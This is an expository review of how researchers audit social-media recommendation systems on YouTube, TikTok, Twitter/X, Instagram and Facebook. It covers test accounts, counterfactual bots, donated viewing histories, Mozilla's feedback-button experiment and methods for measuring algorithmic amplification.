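Early audits of YouTube contradicted each other. As Chandio and colleagues summarize them, Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded in 2019 that recommendations favored popular videos over niche ones, while Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2020 that they tended toward niche and extreme material. Ribeiro and colleagues collected part of their evidence without logging in, so it reveals little about what YouTube recommends to someone with a long viewing history. They also tracked real users who commented on videos and found many moving from moderate to extreme channels, but this does not establish that recommendations caused the move.

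Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave their accounts a history first. They used 100,000 sock puppets, each a separate browser session, and had each one play 100 political videos for 30 seconds apiece. All 100 videos came from one of five categories, from very left to very right. To sort the videos, the researchers looked at the people who had shared each one on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

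Slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, the video's slant is (30 − 10) ÷ 40, or 0.5. The researchers classed videos from 0.2 to 0.6 as right and those above 0.6 as very right.

YouTube's homepage responded to this training. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58% of the very-left accounts. Across the first eight recommendations, the corresponding shares fell to 48% and 33.6%.

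The researchers then had each account start from one video and keep following the "up next" recommendations. The videos became only slightly more extreme along the way. The share from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy and "alt-right" channels, grew but never exceeded 2.5%. Even so, about a third of the accounts were shown at least one such recommendation. The same data can therefore be quoted to criticize YouTube or to defend it, because a small share of recommendations can still reach many accounts. For example, if each recommendation independently has a 1% chance of being problematic, someone who sees 40 of them has a 33% chance of seeing at least one that is (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

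The study shows that YouTube recommends more of what people have already watched. It cannot show how much these recommendations affect what people watch, because someone who has just watched 100 far-right videos would probably watch more of them without any recommendations.

To separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from the viewing histories of real users. Four bots first play the same part of one person's history, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them. One bot then continues with the videos the person actually watched next. The other three each follow a different fixed rule instead: play the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage. These three show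 where the recommendations alone would have led.

Suppose, for example, that 40% of the videos the person went on to watch are highly partisan, compared with 25% for the trained bot that follows "up next" and 5% for a new account that does the same. An auditor who compared the trained bot with the new account would report that YouTube raises partisan viewing by 20 percentage points. Compared with the person's own choices, however, the recommendations lower it by 15 points. If the trained bot had reached 55% instead, the recommendations would have raised partisan viewing by 15 points over the person's own choices.

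In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) cite recent studies of real browsing records, including one by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, that found recommendations are not the main reason people watch ideologically extreme videos on YouTube. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also criticize Haroon and colleagues for using test accounts that follow recommendations blindly, unlike real users.

The counterfactual design measures only the influence of YouTube's recommendations from a given point onward. Earlier recommendations helped form the viewing history that all four bots copy, so any effect they had on the person's tastes over previous months would count as the person's own preference.

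The comparison was just as important in an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions during the 2022 US midterm elections. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed whomever Twitter suggested, and the other half followed people whose posts their existing contacts had shared. Twitter's suggestions led to tightly connected groups that looked like echo chambers, but those groups were less politically uniform than the ones that grew through sharing. Without the second set of accounts, the researchers might have concluded that the suggestions increased political uniformity.

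None of these results shows what YouTube or Twitter was trying to achieve. YouTube's engineers had described a model that predicts viewing time, and a formula based on that prediction could lead one person to watch more partisan content and another to watch less, depending on what else would hold each person's attention.

### How the settings of an audit change its results

Some of the practical choices auditors make affect their findings more than others. Chandio and colleagues tested several of these choices on YouTube by running synchronized accounts that differed in one setting. They trained some accounts on 32 obscure videos, averaging 25,000 views, and others on 32 popular videos about the same subjects, averaging 5.9 million. They then started each account from either an obscure or a popular video on a different subject.

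The starting video influenced later recommendations much more than the training did, because YouTube gave heavy weight to what an account had watched most recently. Two teams that trained their accounts identically could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether YouTube favors niche videos if they chose different starting videos. Other choices mattered less. Accounts that YouTube recognized only by a browser cookie were a workable substitute for logged-in accounts, and the software did not need to play every training video to the end.

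No audit can follow every path through the recommendations. YouTube offered at least 40 after each video, so there are at least 40¹⁰ ten-step paths, or about ten quadrillion. Each path needs its own account, because watching one video changes later recommendations. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths in each tree of recommendations, including one that always took the first recommendation and one that always took the last.

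On a platform where people follow each other, an audit's results also depend on how many accounts the test account follows and how long its sessions last. Suppose a test account follows 50 people who each post twice a day. If it reads 50 posts a day, it sees half of what they post, and ranking can do little more than change the order. If it follows 1,000 such people, the same 50 posts are 2.5% of the total, and ranking decides almost everything it sees. An audit with the first account would probably find a much weaker effect than an audit with the second, even though the ranking formula is the same.

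Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied two settings for test accounts, the number of accounts followed and the number of tweets read per session, in a simulated version of Twitter with 6,363 users. They predicted the users' reactions with models trained on real behavior. In the donated records behind the simulation, the median session was 30 tweets. One earlier audit used accounts that followed only 55 to 59 others and read at least 15 tweets at a time. Another collected 50 tweets twice a day. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti concluded that auditors need realistic values for both settings.

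A difference in how researchers measure feeds can also look like a change in the feed itself. Mosnar and colleagues inferred that TikTok's feed had become much more varied because they found only 10% similarity between the feeds of identical accounts, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. But the 35% was the share of posts that two accounts had in common, while the 10% measured overlap in their videos' hashtags, so the drop does not show that TikTok changed.

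### Accounts guided by AI

The software behind older test accounts identified relevant videos by their hashtags, which limited the tests to subjects that people label consistently. Aarne noted that dances and comedy, both common on TikTok, rarely have a tag that identifies them. Baumann and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, read each video's description and hashtags and judge whether the video matched the account's interest. If the video matched, the software replayed it, liked it and followed its creator. TikTok began to recommend noticeably more gaming videos after an average of 66 videos and more food videos after 140. Because the software always took all three actions together, the experiment measured how fast TikTok responds to strong interest but could not show which action it responded to.

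Kaplan and colleagues used the same model and checked its labels against those of four people. The model was right about nearly every video it labeled as cooking, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. The software skipped those, so an account meant to imitate a cooking fan regularly signaled to TikTok that it wasn't interested in cooking. The model also classified videos only by the text around them, not by the images, which are most of what a human viewer reacts to.

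Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, went further and let the software learn how to behave. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn the highest reward. The program can like, bookmark or skip a video, among other actions. The next video then gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely it matches a chosen topic and one for how negative its mood is. The reward depends on how far those scores are from the researchers' target:

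Reward = 1 − distance from target ÷ √2

If the target is a score of 1 on both measures, a video that scores 0.5 on both earns a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 0.8 on both earns 0.8. The program also accounts for how an action affects later rewards, so it may learn to press "like" on a dieting video because this tends to bring up videos about eating disorders.

In one experiment, this approach led TikTok to show the test account twice as much negative mental-health content as a control account. The result is useful to a regulator studying how easily someone could reach harmful material, and through which actions. It is a poor estimate of what people normally see, because the program searches for such material as efficiently as it can.

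Neither use of AI has made the accounts much more like people. Language models made the accounts better at recognizing a subject, but the accounts still respond to it the same way every time, have only one or two interests, and nothing prompts them to stop watching. Kaplan and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce human behavior. Their question did not require it, because two artificial accounts with the same history are enough to show what a button does. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the most realistic histories in any of these audits, which they copied from real users.

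## Records donated by real users

A test account can copy someone's viewing history, but not how that person would react to the next video. To study real reactions, researchers have asked users for records of what a platform showed them and what they did. These data donations now cover tens of millions of video views, mostly on TikTok. They are good evidence of what people see, but weaker evidence of what a ranking formula rewards, because researchers did not experimentally vary what users did. The main exception is an experiment that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran on YouTube's feedback buttons.

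### Three ways to collect a feed

The first method relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and share it with researchers. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, built an app that sends the request to TikTok automatically. TikTok's file lists a link to each video the user viewed and the time it started, with separate lists of likes, shares, searches and follows. It contains no video titles or descriptions, so researchers must look up each video later, by which time some have disappeared.

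The file also doesn't record how long anyone watched, so researchers estimate this from the gap between start times. If one video starts at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the user presumably watched the first for 12 seconds, although they may have spent some of that time reading comments. The method fails for the last video before a break.

The records users can donate vary by company. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a study by Analysis & Numbers for Denmark's Ministry of Digitalization, used files donated by 219 people, most of them young. YouTube's viewing histories went back to when each account was created, while TikTok's covered about a year. Instagram's files did not list the posts people had seen, so the 104 Instagram donations could not show what was in anyone's feed.

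The second method is a browser extension, a small program that records the page as the user sees it. It can capture the order of the items and the recommendations the user ignored, which a viewing history omits. An extension can also alter the page, so researchers can use it for experiments, such as comparing two feeds. But it works only in a browser, and most people use TikTok on their phones.

The third method is a paid panel. In 2020 The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology companies, began paying people across the United States to install Citizen Browser, a desktop application. Panel members signed in to Facebook through it, and the application regularly captured what Facebook showed them. A panel costs more than an appeal for volunteers, but its organizers can choose whom to recruit and can measure how the group differs from the population.

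All three methods raise privacy problems, since a feed can reveal someone's health or politics and may include posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Citizen Browser automatically removed personal details from what it captured. The Danish project's software filtered out messages and photos on the donor's own computer before upload. According to conference notes on snurb.info, donors still can't easily check what they are sharing, because a TikTok history may consist of hundreds of thousands of bare links.

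None of these methods normally captures the candidates that the platform considered but never showed. Suppose 10% of the videos in someone's feed are about cooking. The donated record would be the same whether 10% of the candidates were about cooking, in which case the ranking left cooking's share unchanged, or only 1% were, in which case the ranking increased it tenfold.

### What TikTok histories suggest about its goals

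Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected TikTok histories donated by 347 people, covering 9.2 million views between July 2020 and February 2022. They aligned the histories by active day, counting from each person's first. Average daily viewing rose from 107 videos on the first day to more than 200 after 80 days, and from 29 minutes to more than 50 after 120 days. The share of videos people liked rose from 6% to 12% for creators they did not follow and from 12% to 18% for creators they did, but the share they watched to the end stayed at about 45%.

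Zannettou and colleagues infer that TikTok probably prioritizes time spent and likes over whether people finish videos. They also suggest that it may be hard to predict which videos people will finish, or that TikTok may deliberately include videos people will skip because the variety brings them back.

The leaked "Algo 101" document supports part of the inference, since it lists time spent as one of two metrics TikTok tries to raise. But the flat completion rate is weak evidence of how well TikTok predicts viewing, because the leaked equation uses expected playtime, not completion. Someone who watches half of a 60-second video adds 30 seconds of playtime, while someone who finishes a 10-second video adds only 10. A feed could therefore keep raising playtime without raising the completion rate.

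The increase in use may also partly reflect who donated. All the donors were still active on TikTok, so the data leave out people who had lost interest and quit. Zannettou and colleagues found the same increase when they repeated the analysis with only the 26% of donors who had at least 120 active days. The increase therefore did not come from less active donors dropping out of the average over time, but it may still come partly from leaving out people who quit.

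In the donated histories, the average number of accounts a participant followed grew from 40 to 350 over 120 days, but the share of watched videos that came from those accounts stayed at about 10%. Zannettou and colleagues suspect that TikTok limits such videos. A formula that favors videos people watch might have the same effect, since participants finished videos from followed accounts less often than videos from other accounts (38–42% versus 44–46%).

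### Two conflicting answers about likes

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the same donations to estimate how much of the feed reflects a user's past behavior. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 users and counted a video as personalized if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. A little over half qualified. To measure how many would qualify by chance, they shuffled videos between users, and about 20% still did. After allowing for this, they estimated that TikTok was drawing on the user's known interests for 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

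Mosnar and colleagues later found values near the bottom of this range with test accounts, and suggested that TikTok might have begun to experiment more with new users. The type of account could also explain the difference. In Vombatkere and colleagues' data, only 31% of the videos shown to bots that behaved randomly qualified, before adjusting for chance.

To find out which signals mattered, Vombatkere and colleagues compared the users with the most personalized feeds to those with the least:

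| Behavior | Least personalized feeds | Most personalized feeds | Rated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos liked | 3% | 14% | High |
| Videos from followed accounts | 2% | 30% | High |
| Average portion of a video watched | 84% | 93% | Medium |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% | Low |

They concluded that following and liking were the main drivers of personalization. But the method partly produces this result, because it also uses likes and follows to decide which videos count as personalized. Someone who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the previous 50, and someone who likes 3% has one or two. If any two videos had a 2% chance of sharing a hashtag, a new video would match at least one of seven liked videos about 13% of the time, but a single liked video only 2% of the time. The frequent liker's feed would therefore appear more personalized even if TikTok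 ignored likes.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, studied the videos themselves instead of their hashtags, which can mislead. The tag #reddye appears on videos about hair and on videos about food coloring. They used an AI model, Video-LLaMA, to turn the images and sound of 2.65 million videos from 100 donors into lists of numbers, then sorted the videos into 100 groups. To check the groups, they showed 22 people two sets of videos, only one of which came from a single group. People picked that set 85% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

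On a typical day, a user spent about half of their viewing time on five groups of videos. By the next day, about four of those five had changed, and over six months a user's top five accounted for 22% of viewing time. The same feed could therefore look narrow in a one-day study and varied in a six-month one.

Masood and colleagues then tested the common belief that liking a video immediately brings more like it. They measured how much each liked or shared video differed from those shown before and after it, on a scale where two gaming videos were 28 apart and a gaming video and a concert were about 58 apart. The ten videos after a liked or shared video were less similar to it than the ten before, by an average of 4.6 for likes and 5.3 for shares. When they compared 100 videos on each side, the differences shrank to 0.35 and 0.54. They concluded that likes and shares have little effect on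 what TikTok recommends next.

The comparison counts against a large immediate effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one. People may be most likely to like a video during a run of similar ones. Because such runs eventually end, the feed could drift away from the subject even if the like prolonged the run. A better test would compare these runs with similar ones in which the user watched a video to the end but didn't like it. TikTok's website also loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so if the app works similarly, it may have chosen several of the next ten before the user pressed the like button.

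Vombatkere and colleagues rated likes as a major influence, while Masood and colleagues found almost no immediate effect. The leaked equation can't resolve the disagreement because it gives no weights. The exports add to the uncertainty because their records of likes can be incomplete. Zannettou and colleagues found two months in which no donor's file contained any likes, and only 66 of Masood and colleagues' 100 donors had a usable list of likes. Mosnar and colleagues found that likes were missing for most of their test accounts.

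### Larger collections and the people in them

The Washington Post gathered viewing histories from 1,100 TikTok users, covering about 15 million videos, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* The newspaper's award entry, *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’* (Online Journalism Awards), describes this as the largest database of TikTok user data ever assembled. Gallagher's *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (2025) reports that light users in the Post's study went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after one week and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. The increase among light users fits Zannettou and colleagues' results. But if the Post classed people as light users because of a quiet first week, some of the increase would have happened anyway as they returned to their usual habits.

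The Post also measured how persistently a subject stays in the feed, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) explains. For each video, it compared the number of videos on the same subject among the previous 50 and the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos people had watched almost to the end and for those they had skipped. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for one about mental health. A TikTok spokesperson said the method was incomplete and did not reflect how the recommendation system works.

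The difference doesn't establish that TikTok favors mental-health videos. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, suggested that people who see them may stay longer or spend more, but that the effect could also be unintentional. Edelson, who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that people may want such videos only sometimes. If so, skipping one wouldn't reliably show that someone had lost interest, and a system that predicted viewing well might learn to give skips less weight.

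A claim about YouTube based on the Danish collection has a similar problem. Analysis & Numbers report that donors' daily time on YouTube has risen from 36 to 70 minutes since the company introduced Shorts, its short-video format, and they attribute the rise to Shorts. But the donors also grew older over those years, and teenagers may spend more time on YouTube as they get older, with or without Shorts. The donors' median age was 20 when they donated, and many had opened their accounts before they were 15.

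Few people agree to donate, and those who do can be unusual. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people who had already completed a survey about TikTok. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never responded again, so at most 14% of those invited donated. Zannettou and colleagues advertised in the United States and offered up to $20, but just over half of their donors lived in Africa. Some people submitted the same history under several email addresses, and the researchers rejected 31 duplicate or nearly duplicate donations.

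In Germany, 681 people donated their TikTok histories for a study of the 2025 federal election. About 80% of them voted for the Greens or the Left Party, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung, one of the organizers. *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 624 of the histories. Political content made up about 5% of what people watched, and most of it matched their stated preferences. The researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favored extreme political content. This is reasonably good evidence about left-wing users, but the study had so few right-wing donors that it could easily have missed a bias in TikTok's recommendations that mainly affected them.

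### Mozilla's studies of YouTube

Mozilla's first large study, the *YouTube Regrets Report*, covers 3,362 YouTube videos that people regretted watching. They reported the videos between July 2020 and May 2021 through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Although 37,380 people installed the extension, Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* page shows that only 1,662 of them, about 4%, sent a report.

According to Mozilla, volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Where Mozilla knew which videos a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43.6% of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to them. Regretted videos also gained 70% more views a day than other videos the volunteers watched.

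These figures suggest that YouTube recommended videos for reasons other than a match with recent viewing, and that regret did little to stop a video from spreading. They don't show that YouTube rewards regrettable videos. People choose their own searches, so they would probably regret fewer search results than recommendations even if the recommendations were excellent. And if YouTube tends to recommend popular videos, the regretted videos would have high view counts for that reason alone.

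In 2022 Mozilla used the extension to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. The experiment had 22,722 participants and collected data on more than 567 million recommended videos, according to Mozilla's *Does this button work?* The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, which did different things for different groups of participants, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, sent "Not interested", sent "Don't recommend channel", or removed the video from the participant's watch history. For a control group it did nothing. Researchers then reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether YouTube was still recommending the kind of video people had rejected, and used a machine-learning model to help analyze the rest.

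Everyone saw the same button, and Mozilla assigned the groups at random, so any difference between them came from the signal that YouTube received. The results appear in The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
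| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

People whose button sent a dislike would still get about 88 unwanted recommendations for every 100 in the control group. The experiment therefore shows that a dislike only slightly reduces recommendations of similar videos. It doesn't measure the ranking weight on dislikes, because YouTube might penalize the disliked video heavily without treating the dislike as evidence against similar ones. The company objected that its controls were never meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, which would explain a small effect on videos that human reviewers considered similar.

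TikTok's "Not Interested" button appeared much more effective in the test-account study by Kaplan and colleagues, where software pressed it on every cooking video it recognized. Mozilla's volunteers pressed theirs when they chose to, and many presumably had years of viewing history that conflicted with their feedback. The difference in results may be due as much to how people and bots use a button as to any difference between TikTok and YouTube.

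### How platforms blocked collection

Citizen Browser's best-known finding contradicted a public statement by Facebook. In October 2020 Zuckerberg told US senators that the company had stopped recommending political groups ahead of the election. In January 2021 The Markup reported that Facebook had still been recommending such groups to Citizen Browser's panel in December. Facebook later blamed technical problems. The panel's data showed what Facebook recommended, but not whether the recommendations continued by mistake or because they raised some internal metric.

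Later in 2021 The Markup found that Facebook had changed its web page code in a way that disrupted automated collection of posts. An extension or panel application has to identify the posts and advertisements on a page, so even a change that users can't see may break it and leave gaps in the data that can look like changes in the feed.

Facebook also took direct action against researchers. Edelson and McCoy at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers used a browser extension to record the political advertisements Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its other research tools. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official publicly denied that the settlement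 required this. Because the project studied advertising, its loss hurt research on who was targeting voters more than research on how Facebook ranked ordinary posts.

Researchers lost a source of more direct evidence about ranking in a dispute over Instagram. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. The group also tracked every post by a set of creators the volunteers followed, so it had a record of what Instagram could have shown them, which most donation studies lack. Pictures of women in swimwear or underwear, or of bare-chested men, appeared in 21% of the creators' posts but in 30% of those that reached the volunteers' feeds.

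This is good evidence that Instagram's ranking gave such pictures extra exposure, but it doesn't show that Instagram rewarded nudity as such. A formula that only predicted likes would do the same if people liked those pictures more. Separating the two explanations would have required more data on how users reacted. Facebook, which owns Instagram, disputed the method and said the project broke its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch shut the project down in July 2021, saying Facebook had threatened it with further action, and deleted the collected data.

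Companies can't block GDPR requests in the same way, because the law entitles users to their data, but they can still make the files hard to use. The Danish researchers needed descriptions of 5.3 million different TikTok videos, but TikTok's official research tool let them look up only 20,000 a day, so they created many bot accounts to open the links. This cost 15,000 Danish kroner, and after a month they had details for about one million videos.

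## Comparing the ranked feed with an unranked one

AlgorithmWatch could measure Instagram's amplification of swimwear pictures because it knew both what creators had posted and what reached their followers. Ranking raised the pictures' share from 21% of what creators posted to 30% of what followers saw, an increase of 43%. Much of the work on amplification concerns Twitter, now X, where users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one.

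### How to measure amplification

The usual formula compares exposure under ranking with exposure in a baseline feed:

Amplification = (exposure under ranking ÷ exposure in the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

Suppose 60 of every 1,000 people with a ranked feed see a politician's posts on a given day, compared with 40 of every 1,000 with a chronological feed. The amplification is then 50%. A value of zero would mean ranking made no difference, and −50% would mean it halved the audience.

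The result depends on the baseline. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, suggest the chronological feed for Twitter and a mix of posts from friends and followed pages for other platforms. Even on Twitter there is more than one candidate. Suppose the accounts someone follows publish 200 posts in a day, and a televised debate that evening fills the most recent ones with politics:

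| | Posts | Political posts | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything published that day | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| The latest 20 posts | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| The ranked feed | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Ranking doubled the share of politics compared with everything published that day but cut it by a third compared with the latest posts, so an auditor could truthfully report an increase or a decrease, depending on the baseline.

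The comparison also depends on whether researchers count the people each author reaches or each author's share of the posts in a feed. If people with a ranked feed read twice as many posts, most authors will reach more people even if no author's share changes.

Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have no obvious baseline. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) excludes them from its amplification figures for this reason, although they made up about 37% of the recorded feeds. The same exclusion on TikTok would remove most of the feed, since only about a tenth of the videos in donated histories came from followed accounts.

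A chronological feed also reflects earlier ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned US users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants (Nature Asia, 2026). Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. Those activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so a later comparison of the two feeds would understate the effect of ranking.

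### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included Twitter employees, compared this group, which contained nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The researchers tracked posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

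All the major parties reached more people in the ranked feed, and some reached more than three times as many. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief.

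The party difference disappeared when Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately. This can happen because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In party A, both politicians reach the same 100 people in chronological feeds but different people in ranked feeds, so the party's total audience grows from 100 to 400. In party B, the chronological audiences are separate and the ranked audiences are identical, so the party reaches 200 people either way. Party A's amplification is 300% and party B's is zero, although each politician's amplification is 100%.

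Random assignment makes this evidence stronger than that of most outside studies, but the two groups were not fully separate. People with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared, which Huszár and colleagues expected to shrink the measured differences. They also disclosed that Twitter had used earlier differences between the groups to improve the ranking system it was now auditing, but they did not name the measures Twitter was trying to improve. They did not establish why the right gained more.

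### Outside comparisons of Twitter and X

Browser extensions normally miss the posts that ranking left out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that obtaining those posts separately can be prohibitively expensive. Bouchaud and colleagues collected such posts in early 2023 by downloading millions of posts through Twitter's data service. They compared what 463 volunteers saw over several weeks with what the accounts those volunteers followed had published.

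Toxic posts (insults, threats or obscenities) made up a 48.7% larger share of the feeds than of the published posts. The feed share of posts from accounts with fewer than 576 followers was almost double their share of published posts. Ranking showed left and center-left volunteers more posts from accounts that shared their views. For the 33 center-right volunteers, it reduced posts from like-minded accounts by 24% and increased posts from accounts further to the right by 88%. The center-right group is small and the estimates are imprecise, but a simple rule such as "show people what they agree with" does not fit both groups.

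In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled which feed users saw instead of reconstructing a baseline. In late 2023, their extension restricted 243 US users to the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order. Links to news sites appeared in 0.94% of posts in the ranked week and 3.26% in the chronological week, an amplification of −71%. The news sources in the ranked week were also slightly less extreme and less aligned with the user's own politics, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The sources' reliability did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two weeks.

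Wang and colleagues rated the outlets behind links, which appeared in fewer than one in 100 posts in the ranked week. Their finding can be consistent with evidence that Twitter's ranking favored partisan and hostile posts, because a feed can contain both fewer links to partisan websites and more angry posts about politics.

People loaded about 700 more posts in the week with the ranked feed than in the week with the chronological one, and they liked, reposted or replied more often. Their satisfaction with X was almost the same in both weeks, at 3.21 out of 5 for the ranked feed and 3.23 for the chronological one.

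### What people react to and what they say they want

A chronological baseline reflects whom people choose to follow, but not which of those accounts' posts they want to see. Someone might follow a comedian for the jokes and be glad when ranking leaves out the tour dates. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore asked users directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds, shuffled them together, and had the user rate every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

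The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating by users | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
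| Wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users rated the political tweets selected by Twitter's ranked feed lower than the recent ones in the unranked feed. If Twitter had ranked tweets by what users say they want, its selections should have scored higher. Twitter's own randomized tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The most likely explanation is that Twitter tuned the feed to what people did. The evidence for this is strongest for political tweets, since users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall. People may also misreport their tastes, for instance by denying that they enjoy an argument.

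Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed based on stated wishes is therefore a useful but hardly neutral baseline. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected.

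Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024 and measured how much each cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human ratings then identified which of these values each post expressed.

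The values expressed by the accounts users followed matched the users' own fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans), though in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that X's model shows them more such posts as a result.

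The study supports the point that X promotes what people react to, but its evidence on replies is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65. Posts that were popular across X also tended to match Republican users' values better, so the party gap could come partly from other users' behavior. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, overstates the result by reporting that people engage more with content they disagree with, which isn't true of their likes or reposts.

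### What the published weights confirm

The weights Twitter published in spring 2023, a few weeks after Milli and colleagues collected their data, support their conclusion. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Twitter took some account of users' stated wishes by applying a large penalty for negative feedback, but few people give such feedback.

The match is weaker for Epstein and colleagues, who cite the same ratio of 27 but use data from the autumn of 2024. X published no new working weights between 2023 and 2026. By August 2026 the ratio had fallen to 10, and nobody outside X knows when it changed. If 6.8% of reactions are replies and the rest are likes and reposts, the 2023 weights would give replies between a half and two-thirds of the total points, depending on the mix. The August 2026 weights would give them between 27% and 42%.

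Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported the explanation based on replies. In a post responding to the study, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that X knew angry replies were spreading such posts. Bier added that X had fixed this in July 2026 by giving predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts. The similar bonus in the August code only quadruples the reply weight.

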